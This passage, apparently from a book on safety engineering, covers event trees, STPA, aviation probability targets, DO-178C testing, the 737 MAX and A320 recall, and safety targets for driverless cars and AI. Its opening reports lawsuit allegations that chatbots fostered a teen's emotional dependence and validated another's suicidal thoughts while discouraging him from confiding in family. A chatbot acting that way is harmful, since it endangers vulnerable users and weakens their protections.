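
On the fourth path, the program's output affects what a person wants, or what they believe about themselves and other people. A misinformed operator still wants the right outcome, and a correct reading would stop her from causing harm, but on this path there may be no single false statement to correct. The most detailed accounts come from lawsuits over chatbots and suicide, and are largely allegations.

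In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that he had become emotionally dependent on a character in Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters, and that the company had designed the app to have this effect. In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. This is close to the distinction between compasses and books in the mushroom case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the app caused the death.

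The parents of a 16-year-old filed *Raine v. OpenAI* in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and argued in its reply to the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than a hundred times.

Causation is much harder to establish here than it was at Tyler, where Hager could type the same keys again and measure the dose. Nobody can repeat a person's last months without the chatbot, and suicide usually has several causes. Family and friends are among the main protections for someone in danger. If the complaint against OpenAI is right, the output that endangered him also weakened that protection, which did not happen in the other cases.

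A program that gives accurate help to someone who already intends an attack does not quite fit any of the four paths. As on the third path, the person acts on the program's output, but here the output is correct and the person intends harm. Engineers therefore have to consider what information the program will provide as well as the errors it might make.

### Counting with an event tree

Once engineers know how a program's output could injure someone, they can use an event tree to estimate how often it will. The tree starts from one triggering event and takes the protections in order, splitting at each one into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Multiplying the probabilities along a path through the tree gives the probability of the outcome at its end.

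Suppose an AI agent drafts drug orders for a group of hospitals. All the numbers here are invented. The agent drafts 10 million orders a year, and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. A pharmacist reviews every draft and catches 95% of the dangerous ones. An automatic dose limit then catches 90% of the rest. The number of dangerous orders that get through each year is

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 50$$

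or 5 per million. In stages, 10,000 drafts are dangerous, 500 of them get past the pharmacist, and 50 get past the dose limit as well.

The last factor, 0.10, is the one to worry about. It has to be the chance that the limit misses an order the pharmacist has already missed. If the limit misses everything the pharmacist misses, the factor becomes 1, and 500 dangerous orders get through each year. This could happen if both checks relied on the same wrong body weight in the patient's record, so a dangerous dose would pass both. It could also happen if the orders the pharmacist misses are mostly normal doses of the wrong drug, which a dose limit would never catch.

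Testing the limit by itself would not show how many dangerous orders get past both it and the pharmacist. Suppose the hospitals test it on all kinds of dangerous drafts and it catches 90% of them. It would then miss 1,000 of the year's 10,000. Those 1,000 might include all, some or none of the 500 that the pharmacist misses, so anywhere from 0 to 500 dangerous orders could get through. The hospitals would have to test the limit on drafts that pharmacists actually missed, which are hard to collect because nobody noticed them at the time.

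An event tree also includes only the branches its analysts thought of. In 1983 AECL analysed the Therac-25 with a fault tree, which works backwards from a hazard to combinations of causes. The analysis explicitly excluded programming errors. It gave a probability of $10^{-11}$ for the computer selecting the wrong energy and $4 \times 10^{-9}$ for it selecting the wrong mode. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number.

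Trusting numbers like these can cause harm. In September 1985, after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL modified the machines and wrote to customers that the hazard rate had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude". When a patient at Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff looked for other explanations and even X-rayed her heating pad. Their physicist later wrote that they had not believed the accelerator could be at fault after such an improvement in safety.

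Leveson and Turner still agree that drawing a tree shows which single failures, and which combinations of failures, could lead to harm. A tree for the drug orders would be worth drawing even if nobody trusted the figure of 50, because whoever drew it would have to ask what the pharmacist and the dose limit have in common.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Analysts using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, look for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. They first name the losses and hazards, then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom and what information comes back. For each command, they ask how it could lead to a hazard. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might give the command at the wrong time or withhold it, including an inaccurate model of the situation.

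The handbook lists four ways in which a command can be unsafe. For the Therac-25's command to turn on the beam, they might look like this:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Given when it creates a hazard | The beam comes on while its settings and the turntable's position do not match |
| Not given when needed | The tumour goes untreated |
| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The beam comes on before a correction has taken effect |
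| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The beam stays on after the patient has received the prescribed dose |

The analysts turn each entry into a constraint, for example that the beam must never come on unless something independent of the program confirms the turntable's position. They can write that constraint without knowing about the eight-second window or the counter that returned to zero. A consultant for the Hamilton clinic had already recommended an independent position sensor on the turntable in September 1985, six months before the first Tyler overdose and before anyone had found either bug.

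The method also treats the operator as a controller. Her command to proceed is unsafe if the patient has already received the dose, and the analysts would ask what could lead her to give that command anyway. They would find the display, the cryptic message and the two useless monitors, so they can use STPA to trace the third path as well as the first. In the Synnovis case, they would find that doctors keep making treatment decisions after the information they normally rely on has stopped arriving, which is a different problem.

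In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) applies Leveson's reasoning to AI and extends the control structure to managers and regulators. He cites the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which American legislators found problems beyond faulty sensors and badly designed automation. He advises AI developers to assume that the system will fail and to show that they know what to do when it does, instead of relying on how well the model performs.

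The hospitals can use STPA to find the shared patient record that accounts for the difference between expecting 50 dangerous orders and expecting 500, and then put a better number into the event tree. They have to estimate that number separately, because STPA does not produce a probability.

Neither method works as well for the fourth path, where the command to analyse would be a chatbot's reply. Whether that reply is unsafe depends on the state of the person reading it. A sensor could measure the position of the Therac-25's turntable, but the only evidence a chatbot has of a person's state is what they choose to type. A reply that comforts one person may harm another who typed the same words.

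## Deciding how safe the system has to be

The hospitals whose AI agent drafts drug orders expected 50 dangerous orders a year to get past both checks. An event tree can produce that number, but somebody has to decide whether 50 is too many. Engineers try to decide this before building anything, because the answer changes the design. Suppose the hospitals will accept one dangerous order a year getting past the checks, or one in every 10 million orders drafted. With the same two checks, the agent could draft no more than one dangerous order in every 50,000, compared with one in 1,000 now. The hospitals can then work out whether a better agent or a third check would be cheaper. If they chose the target after building the agent, they would be tempted to pick one that it already met.

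### Where aviation's billion hours come from

In the 1970s NASA was sponsoring research on fly-by-wire controls for efficient airliners that would be unstable without a computer. Lala, Landwehr and Meyer recount in a Communications of the ACM column that the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first proposed a target of zero failures, wanting the controls to be as reliable as the wings, which never fall off. Engineers had no way to design to that requirement. In May 1974 the FAA sent NASA a one-page memo with a requirement they could use: a probability of $10^{-9}$, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The figure applied separately to each failure condition that would prevent the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. A failure condition is an outcome, such as the loss of all elevator control, whatever combination of faults causes it.

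The figure goes back to Concorde. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which is guidance for aircraft makers, gives the derivation. In the 1960s British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that roughly a tenth of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems. They concluded that all of Concorde's systems together should cause less than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

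$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 0.1}{100} = 10^{-9}$$

Nobody had counted the hundred conditions, and an aircraft with 300 of them, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA may also accept an estimate of up to three times the limit, because estimates of such rare events are uncertain. The agency says the figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it has kept them because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the European regulator plans to apply the same one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas.

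Aircraft makers must ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. The rule has only narrow exceptions. If experience shows that a failure condition can occur, a calculation that puts its probability below one in a billion is not enough.

### From severity to assurance level

Aircraft makers sort failure conditions into classes by the severity of their effects. The class determines how rare the condition must be and how rigorously the makers must develop any software that could cause it. DO-178, the industry's standard for airborne software, grades that rigour from A to E.

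| Class | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Highest allowed probability per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about $10^{-9}$ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | about $10^{-7}$ | B |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about $10^{-5}$ | C |
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about $10^{-3}$ | D |
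| No safety effect | Inconvenience | no limit | E |

The software levels in the table are not failure rates, so level A does not mean that software fails less than once in a billion hours. The FAA reserves the probabilities for causes that engineers can treat statistically, which excludes programming mistakes. A complex system also has too many possible states to test them all. For software, the FAA therefore accepts a more rigorous process instead of a failure probability. A higher level requires more checks on the code, with more of them done by people who did not write it.

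If engineers put a function in the wrong safety class, they can follow every rule for that class and still do too little. MCAS, the automatic function at the centre of the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Yet Lala and colleagues write that Boeing's self-certification led to MCAS being "declared non-safety-critical".

### Grading a car's hazards when nobody is driving

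Car makers grade hazards under ISO 26262, an international standard for the electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers rate how badly a malfunction could injure someone (severity), how much of the time the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (exposure), and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). Together, these ratings give an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, where D is the strictest, the reverse of aviation's order. Hazards that score low enough get no level, and ordinary quality control covers them.

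Suppose a fault could turn the steering wheel at motorway speed. The crash could kill, cars spend a lot of time at that speed, and hardly any driver could correct a sharp turn in time. The hazard therefore gets the worst grade on all three scales, which puts it at level D. From there, each step down on one scale lowers the level by one. If the fault is weak enough for most drivers to hold the car straight, the level falls to C, and if practically all drivers could do so, it falls to B. The manufacturer can therefore meet a lower safety requirement when more drivers are able to correct the fault.

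Engineers can't give that credit when the car has no driver. The standard lets them consider people outside the car, such as a pedestrian who might jump clear, but they can't rely on this for many hazards. Almost every hazard would therefore get the worst grade for controllability, and the scale would no longer separate a gentle pull on the steering from a violent one. Another part of the car has to make the correction a driver would have made, and engineers then have to grade that part too. Drivers also deal with problems other than driving, and HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, lists medical emergencies and assaults on board among the hazards of automated vehicles.

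ISO 26262 has another gap, because it covers only malfunctions. A driverless car can hit someone while every part works as designed, for instance if its cameras cannot detect a pedestrian against a low sun. The industry wrote ISO 21448 for such cases. Developers assume the equipment has no faults and look for situations the intended behaviour cannot handle. They improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, then search for dangerous situations nobody had listed, until the remaining risk meets a criterion they set. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case and lists topics it must address. It also requires independent assessment and measurements in service that would reveal a wrong assumption.

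Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 sets an acceptable number of deaths per hour. Lala and colleagues object that both standards are about process and that car makers certify their own compliance. They are right about the missing number, but aviation's software levels are requirements on process too. An aircraft maker, however, also has to meet a numerical limit for the failure condition as a whole and satisfy a regulator.

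### Comparing road deaths with aircraft accidents

Road statistics usually give deaths per mile and aviation targets give accidents per hour, so comparing them requires assuming an average driving speed. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release from the U.S. road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. That is about 3.3 deaths per 10 million hours of driving at 30 miles per hour, or 4.4 at the 40 miles per hour that Lala and colleagues use.

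A newer estimate, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles, or 3.1 per 10 million hours at 30 miles per hour. The full-year rate may be higher, since the rate for the first half of 2025 (1.05) was lower than the rate for that whole year.

Aviation allows one severe accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, about a third of the road figure. The one-in-a-billion figure is the share allowed for a single failure condition, so comparing it with the figure for all road deaths would misleadingly make aviation look more than 300 times stricter.

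Even the factor of three isn't a like-for-like comparison, because the road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while the aviation figure counts only accidents caused by the aircraft's systems. Counting accidents instead of deaths matters less to a passenger than it seems, because the number of other people on board doesn't change the chance of being in a crash. But it matters a great deal when comparing total deaths. An airliner that carried 200 people and only just met the target could cause 200 deaths in 10 million hours, far more than a car does in the same time.

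How safe a system has to be also depends on how much people use it. Americans drove for about 110 billion hours in 2025, assuming an average speed of 30 miles per hour. If one person died for every 10 million hours of driving, about 11,000 people would still die every year.

### Which driver a driverless car should match

The least demanding target is to be as safe as the average driver. Its supporters argue that a car even slightly safer than the one it replaces saves lives. If driverless cars 10% safer than the average had done all American driving in 2025, about 3,700 fewer people would have died.

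The European Union's 2022 regulation on approving automated driving systems comes close to parity. A footnote gives $10^{-7}$ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for putting a system on the market. That is a third of the American rate, but it comes from current accident data for European buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use a different measure if it can show that the system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport.

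Lala, Landwehr and Meyer think that matching the safety of human drivers is far too weak a goal. If driverless cars replaced human drivers and were exactly as safe, they would kill about 36,500 Americans a year, or 100 a day. Lala, Landwehr and Meyer doubt that society would accept this, and recall the public reaction when an automated Uber killed one pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They want goals for cars similar to those regulators set for fly-by-wire controls, which had to be a hundred to a thousand times more reliable than highly trained pilots. Even cars 100 times safer than the average driver would kill 365 people a year.

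Their objection is mainly a prediction about what the public will tolerate. It doesn't show that parity would increase deaths, since about as many people die on the roads already. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that tolerability is a social and political matter, and note that people seem to accept deaths in cars more readily than in aircraft or trains. They also report a judgment that deaths caused by autonomous vehicles are 100 times less tolerable than deaths caused by human drivers, but give no source for it. If a few deaths would lead the public to reject driverless cars, a stricter target could save more lives in the long run. But it would also keep cars that are already safer than the average driver off the road for longer. The choice depends on how long the improvement would take and how people would react in the meantime, and both are hard to predict.

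A better argument against parity is that the average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. By NHTSA's figures, distracted-driving crashes kill roughly 3,500 people a year. A computer that never gets distracted could match the average and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person, so a careful driver who switched to it would be less safe.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 compares automated vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers. Regulators can test for careful driving one situation at a time. Under the European Union's regulation, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at walking pace. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. However, a car could pass every listed test and still make a mistake that no person would make. Regulators therefore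 also need an overall rate of harm, but official death rates don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

The accident rate used to set a safety target should come from comparable driving. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wants targets to use recent accident data for the particular area and service. It warns against judging automated valet parking by decades-old national averages. A driverless taxi that operates only in a city in good weather shouldn't get credit for being safer than drivers on icy country roads. ETSC also wants the target to be stricter than current performance, because automated driving is meant to help make roads safer.

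Overall rates can also hide a transfer of risk. If driverless cars killed far fewer passengers and slightly more pedestrians, total deaths would fall, but people who never chose to ride in one would be worse off. Bloomfield and Rushby say that decisions about tolerable risk have to consider who bears the risk and who gets the benefit, which is a reason to set a separate limit on the risk to pedestrians.

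Requiring driverless cars to be at least as safe as average drivers in comparable conditions seems reasonable for a small trial, but a poor permanent target. A thousand cars that each drive ten hours a day would cause about one death a year at the average rate for American drivers. A million such cars would cause about 1,200, and one faulty update could reach them all. It would make sense to lower the permitted death rate as the fleet grows.

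### A target for general-purpose AI

To set a safety target the way aviation does, engineers need a unit of use, a list of failure conditions and a severity for each. A company that builds a specific product on a language model can define these, as the hospitals did when they counted dangerous drug orders. The model's developer usually can't, because the same wrong dose might appear in a novelist's draft or in instructions to a nurse, and an hour of use could involve either.

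AI companies' safety frameworks mostly set capability thresholds instead. A typical threshold is the point at which a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and the company promises stronger protections for any model that reaches it. The threshold determines when the company should add protections, but not how often the protected system may fail.

One reason to avoid a number here is that nobody has good statistics on how often people would attempt such an attack with a model's help. There is also a precedent in aviation, where the FAA exempts some evacuation equipment from its probability limits because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. But that exemption covers only a few items on an aircraft whose other systems have numerical limits, while a framework with only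 capability thresholds has no numerical limits at all.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) observe that the main regulatory frameworks for AI, including the EU's AI Act, require risk to be acceptable but don't set a numerical limit. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. Statistical tools would then estimate an upper bound on the system's failure rate by making small random changes to inputs and recording how the outputs change. The tools don't need access to the model's internals. Levy and Perl demonstrate the scheme on an automatic braking system.

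Separating the two stages is useful because it stops a developer from presenting a choice about acceptable risk as a technical result. The number itself is harder to interpret, because the tools measure how often a random disturbance makes a network misclassify something, while aviation's limits apply to dangerous events per hour of flight. To convert one to the other, an engineer would need to know how often such disturbances occur and how often a misclassification injures someone. The method also leaves out deliberate attacks. For a general-purpose model, the first stage may be the harder one, since the authority would have to define a range of inputs for a product that accepts almost any text.

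A safety target for AI also has to account for scale. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that gives a billion answers a day would give 1,000 harmful ones daily. Aviation's standard is that no catastrophe should be expected in the life of a whole fleet. For a model that gives a billion answers a day for two years, that would mean less than one catastrophic answer in about 700 billion.

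A system that gives 1,000 harmful answers a day might be tolerable if they only waste people's time, but clearly not if they encourage people to kill themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable "when replicated on a vast scale", and criticise AI safety commitments that cover only the worst cases. They also ask how a large volume of small harms, such as distress from conversations with a chatbot, compares with pollution and injuries from an AI-controlled chemical plant. The formula for expected cost treats a thousand small harms as equal to one that is a thousand times worse, but many people would not. Britain faced similar questions about nuclear power and held a public inquiry, after which its safety regulator published an account of how it decides which risks are tolerable.

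## Specifying and checking conventional flight and vehicle software

Once an aircraft maker has decided how much harm a software error could do, the rest of the work follows an established routine. People who say engineers already know how to make software safe usually mean this routine, and they have a reasonable case. Airlines have flown computer-controlled airliners for decades, American and European regulators accept the same software standard, and the techniques are ordinary.

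The standard for flight software is DO-178C, which the industry published in 2011 to replace a version from 1992. It lists objectives and requires the developer to produce evidence for each one, but it doesn't tell programmers how to write code. Level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, has 71 objectives, and level C has 62. The two levels differ more in who does the checking. Somebody other than the developer has to check 30 of the objectives at level A, but only five at level C.

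### From requirements to code

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes a hierarchy of four levels: system requirements, high-level software requirements, low-level software requirements and source code. For altitude hold, the system requirement is the permitted band of altitudes, and a high-level software requirement would specify the correction the program must command when the measured altitude drifts. The low-level requirements specify the formula, the units and the limits on each value in enough detail for a programmer to write the code without asking for more information.

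Engineers then trace these levels in both directions. They must be able to follow every system requirement down to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and to find a requirement behind every piece of code. Zietsman notes that code without a requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly. Such code can escape the hazard analysis, for example if a programmer leaves in a routine from an earlier aircraft and nobody knows it is there.

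Programmers sometimes need to add a requirement that no higher-level requirement calls for, such as a limit on how often the program reads a sensor. They have to report these additions to the people doing the safety assessment, who may see a hazard the programmers missed.

Reviewers check each level against the one above it and look for requirements that are ambiguous, contradictory or untestable. Someone who did not produce the evidence must review and accept it. These checks do not catch mistakes in the system requirements at the top.

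Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code, because someone who reads the code first tends to test what the code does instead of what it should do. If the autopilot must disconnect above a certain rate of descent, they try rates just below and just above the limit, and also impossible readings that only a broken sensor would send. Software tools also need approval if engineers rely on them in place of a check. According to Zietsman, the developer must requalify a tool that has changed, and if only the tool's surroundings have changed, must show that the change makes no difference.

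Finally, engineers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. If no test reached a piece of code, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision in the program evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage.

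### Testing each condition on its own

Under this criterion, as Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, define it, the tests must show that each condition in a decision independently and correctly affects the outcome. Suppose a program disconnects the autopilot when "(A and B) or C" is true. A means that one sensor reports a steep dive, B means that a second sensor reports one, and C means that the pilot has pressed the disconnect button. Four tests are enough:

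| Test | A | B | C | Autopilot disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and their results are opposite. Tests 1 and 3 differ only in B, and tests 3 and 4 differ only in C.

Suppose the programmer typed "or" instead of "and", so that one faulty sensor could disconnect the autopilot. Tests 2 and 3 would expose the mistake. Tests that meet Level B's criterion might not, because two are enough to satisfy it and the faulty program could pass both, one where all three conditions are false and one where the pilot presses the button.

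Testing every combination of conditions would be even more thorough, but a decision with $n$ conditions has $2^n$ combinations, and NASA's software engineering handbook says that running them all is often impractical. Modified condition/decision coverage can need as few as $n+1$ tests, so a decision with 20 conditions might take 21 tests instead of more than a million.

*A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) reports that a survey of the aviation software industry found many developers who considered the coverage requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. Part of the difficulty was that little had been published on how to meet it, and staff from NASA, Boeing, Rockwell Collins and the FAA later wrote a joint tutorial (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, 2001).

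Running only four tests can miss errors, because none of them makes all three conditions true at once. If the programmer had mistakenly made the decision true when either the sensors agreed on a dive or the pilot pressed the button, but not both, all four tests would still pass. The autopilot would then stay engaged when the pilot pressed the button during a real dive. A tester working from a requirement that the button must always disconnect the autopilot would probably try that case, which is one reason to start from the requirements and use coverage only to find gaps.

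Coverage also doesn't measure whether the programmer left out a necessary condition. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish what a test measured ("we found no errors while reaching full coverage") from what engineers want to conclude from it (for example, that the program contains no unreachable code), and they want an explicit theory to connect the two. No such theory can justify concluding from full coverage that the program is safe, because a program that reads one sensor can have full coverage even if it should have read two.

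### The accident record

Bloomfield and Rushby call these processes "quite elementary" and say they use very little mathematical proof. Yet Bloomfield and Rushby attribute no modern aircraft accident to failed verification. The failures were in requirements validation, and may have resulted from a wrong description of the environment, a poor hazard analysis or wider problems in the organisation.

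Levy and Perl describe the record differently, saying that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. Their claim depends on what counts as a software failure. A program that carries out a dangerous requirement exactly has not failed in the engineer's sense, so a crash it causes does not contradict them. Bloomfield and Rushby are more useful because they identify where the mistakes were. They call the two 737 MAX crashes a typical, though egregious, example.

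### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward. At steep nose-up angles, the engines tended to lift the nose further, which made the controls feel lighter than the rules allowed. To compensate, Boeing added a function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high.

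In the original design, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it needed to move the tail further, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. Boeing also dropped the acceleration requirement, because acceleration is low in those conditions. MCAS then depended on a single angle-of-attack sensor, although the aircraft had two. It could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

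Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that one failed sensor could defeat. The rating rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within a few seconds. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing's engineers had recorded that the outcome would be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond.

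The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board also found that Boeing had tested unwanted MCAS activations in a simulator without the other effects of a failed sensor. In a real aircraft, the failure also makes the control column shake to warn of a stall and sets off airspeed and altitude warnings at the same time. Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so crews had to diagnose a function they had never heard of.

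On 29 October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A replacement sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high. The crew of the previous flight had encountered the same fault, switched off the electric trim that moves the tail, and landed safely. The pilots of Flight 610 countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. On 10 March 2019 Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another sensor failed, killing 157 people and bringing the total to 346. Its crew switched off the electric trim, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They turned the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

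Most of this supports Bloomfield and Rushby. MCAS did what its designers had specified, and more testing against the specification would have confirmed that. Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. It now compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and cannot overpower a pilot pulling on the column.

The claim "no accident due to verification" is slightly overstated, because the 737 MAX had a verification failure that played a part in the Lion Air crash, according to Indonesia's investigators. The aircraft was supposed to warn its crew whenever the two sensors disagreed. On most of the aircraft the warning didn't work, because the display software made it depend on an optional indicator that many airlines had not bought. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that the software did not meet the requirement for the warning, and that its engineers had known since 2017. The investigators listed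 the missing warning among the contributing factors, partly because a working one could have helped mechanics find the bad sensor. It was a minor factor compared with the design of MCAS.

### The A320 recall

The 2025 recall of A320-family aircraft is harder to classify. The JetBlue flight that prompted it was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that reproduces American investigators' records. Airbus's preliminary assessment identified a concern with the software design of the elevator aileron computer (ELAC) as a possible contributing factor.

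On 28 November 2025, four weeks after the incident, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Engineers have long known that a particle from space can flip a single bit in a computer's memory, turning a 0 into a 1. The newsletter of the Safety-Critical Systems Club, SCSC (2026), lists common protections, including extra bits that reveal an error, voting between computers, and storing important values three times. How well the same hardware tolerates the same radiation can therefore depend on its software.

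The suspect software was version L104. Airbus alerted airlines the same day in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), and regulators in Europe and the United States immediately made the change compulsory. EASA required airlines to install version L103+ before the next flight, except for up to three flights without passengers to reach a workshop. For most aircraft this meant going back to older software. Dawn's *Airbus recalls A320s after flight-control incident* (2025), citing industry sources, put the share at about two-thirds, while ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025) reported that some older aircraft were thought to need new hardware.

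Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) puts the whole fleet at about 6,000 jets and says a "significant number" might need the fix, though headlines gave 6,000 as the size of the recall. The FAA's US order, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), covered 2,007 aircraft and estimated that about 550 of them might need work, at three hours of labour each. The Nation's *Airbus Confirms A320 Fleet Fix Near Completion After Global Safety Scare* reports that fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide were still waiting for the fix by the Monday after the alert.

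In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* (2025), a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, one contributor found it "flabbergasting" that the developers had apparently got the system right, developed it further, and then got it wrong. Another pointed out that a condition in new software could in theory be more susceptible to radiation than the code it replaced.

It is still unclear whether this was a failure of requirements or of verification. The requirements were at fault if they didn't specify how the new function should behave when its data was corrupted, but if they did and L104 didn't comply, the checks missed it. EASA's order of July 2026 still describes the malfunction only as a possible factor. Nobody died, so the accident record stands, but an accident record can't show whether software is sound or luck has prevented accidents.

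The recall also shows a strength of the practice beyond writing good code. Airbus knew which version each aircraft carried and had an earlier version with years of service behind it, and regulators could ground the aircraft until airlines had replaced the software. Still, the aircraft flew with L104 for the four weeks it took to connect one brief pitch-down to the software.

Regulators don't treat every software error this way. In September 2026, CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets* reported an error that could disengage an automated guidance system during an aborted landing. Within a week, the FAA concluded that a 737 software issue, apparently the same one, was not a safety hazard (Johnsson, *FAA finds Boeing 737 software issue isn't a safety hazard*, 2026). Certified software contains errors, and the regulator judges them by their possible effects on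 the aircraft.

### Why testing alone is not enough

All these reviews and traces are indirect evidence. For the most critical functions, engineers can't replace them with the simpler method of running the finished software long enough to see how often it fails. Two papers from 1993 explain why: Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*.

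Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ per hour, in conditions like those of the test. The chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is

$$e^{-\lambda t}$$

If the target is one failure per billion hours, even a failure-free test lasting a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, would not be enough to show that a program meets it. A program that fails exactly once per billion hours on average has a 37% chance of running that long without a failure, and one that fails twice as often has a 14% chance. To be 95% confident of meeting the target, engineers would need about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years.

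Engineers could test many copies of the program at once, but 10,000 copies running day and night would still need 34 years. The test inputs would also have to resemble real flights very closely, including the rare combinations that cause trouble, and engineers can't be sure they do when nobody has seen those combinations yet. Fixing a failure would create a different program, so engineers would have to start counting test hours again.

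Hours in service have the same problem. If 6,000 airliners each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take about 55 years to fly a billion hours, and airlines don't keep the same software that long. The A320 recall shows why the count has to restart when the software changes, because the long service of earlier ELAC software provided little evidence about L104.

Littlewood and Strigini say that if engineers know only that a program has run for $t$ hours without failing, they should give it about an even chance of running another $t$ hours without failing. A thousand hours of testing without a failure therefore justifies modest confidence about the next thousand hours and almost none about the next billion.

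Bloomfield and Rushby think that having separate teams write different versions of a program probably makes a system considerably safer, but that it is very hard to show by how much. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can justify assuming independence. Programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult, and proving that two versions almost never fail together would take as much testing as proving that one almost never fails.

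So aviation relies on understanding the program as well as running it. Reviewers can reason about what a piece of code will do for a whole range of inputs, while each test tries only one. But nobody can convert this understanding into a number, so the software levels have no failure rates attached. The argument for the process is partly that it makes sense and partly that software developed this way has performed well so far.

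### What the record depends on

The accident record is good, but the software standard is only part of the reason. Aircraft makers also duplicate equipment, design aircraft so that no single failure should cause a catastrophe, and put two pilots in the cockpit. On the JetBlue flight, the autopilot stayed engaged and corrected the pitch-down. The accident record leaves out errors that a backup or a pilot caught in time, so judging the software by the number of crashes may overstate its reliability.

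Aviation also earned this record on functions that engineers could specify completely. Altitude hold has few inputs and one purpose, and a programmer can say what it should do for every reading. Tracing and coverage depend on such complete specifications. They are far less useful for a function that has to recognise a cyclist, because nobody can write its low-level requirements.

Safety also depends on trained crews. The 737 MAX shows how heavily a safety argument can rely on them, and how badly it can fail when it assumes that a surprised crew will react like a prepared one. A safety argument that assumes ordinary drivers will react quickly is even weaker.

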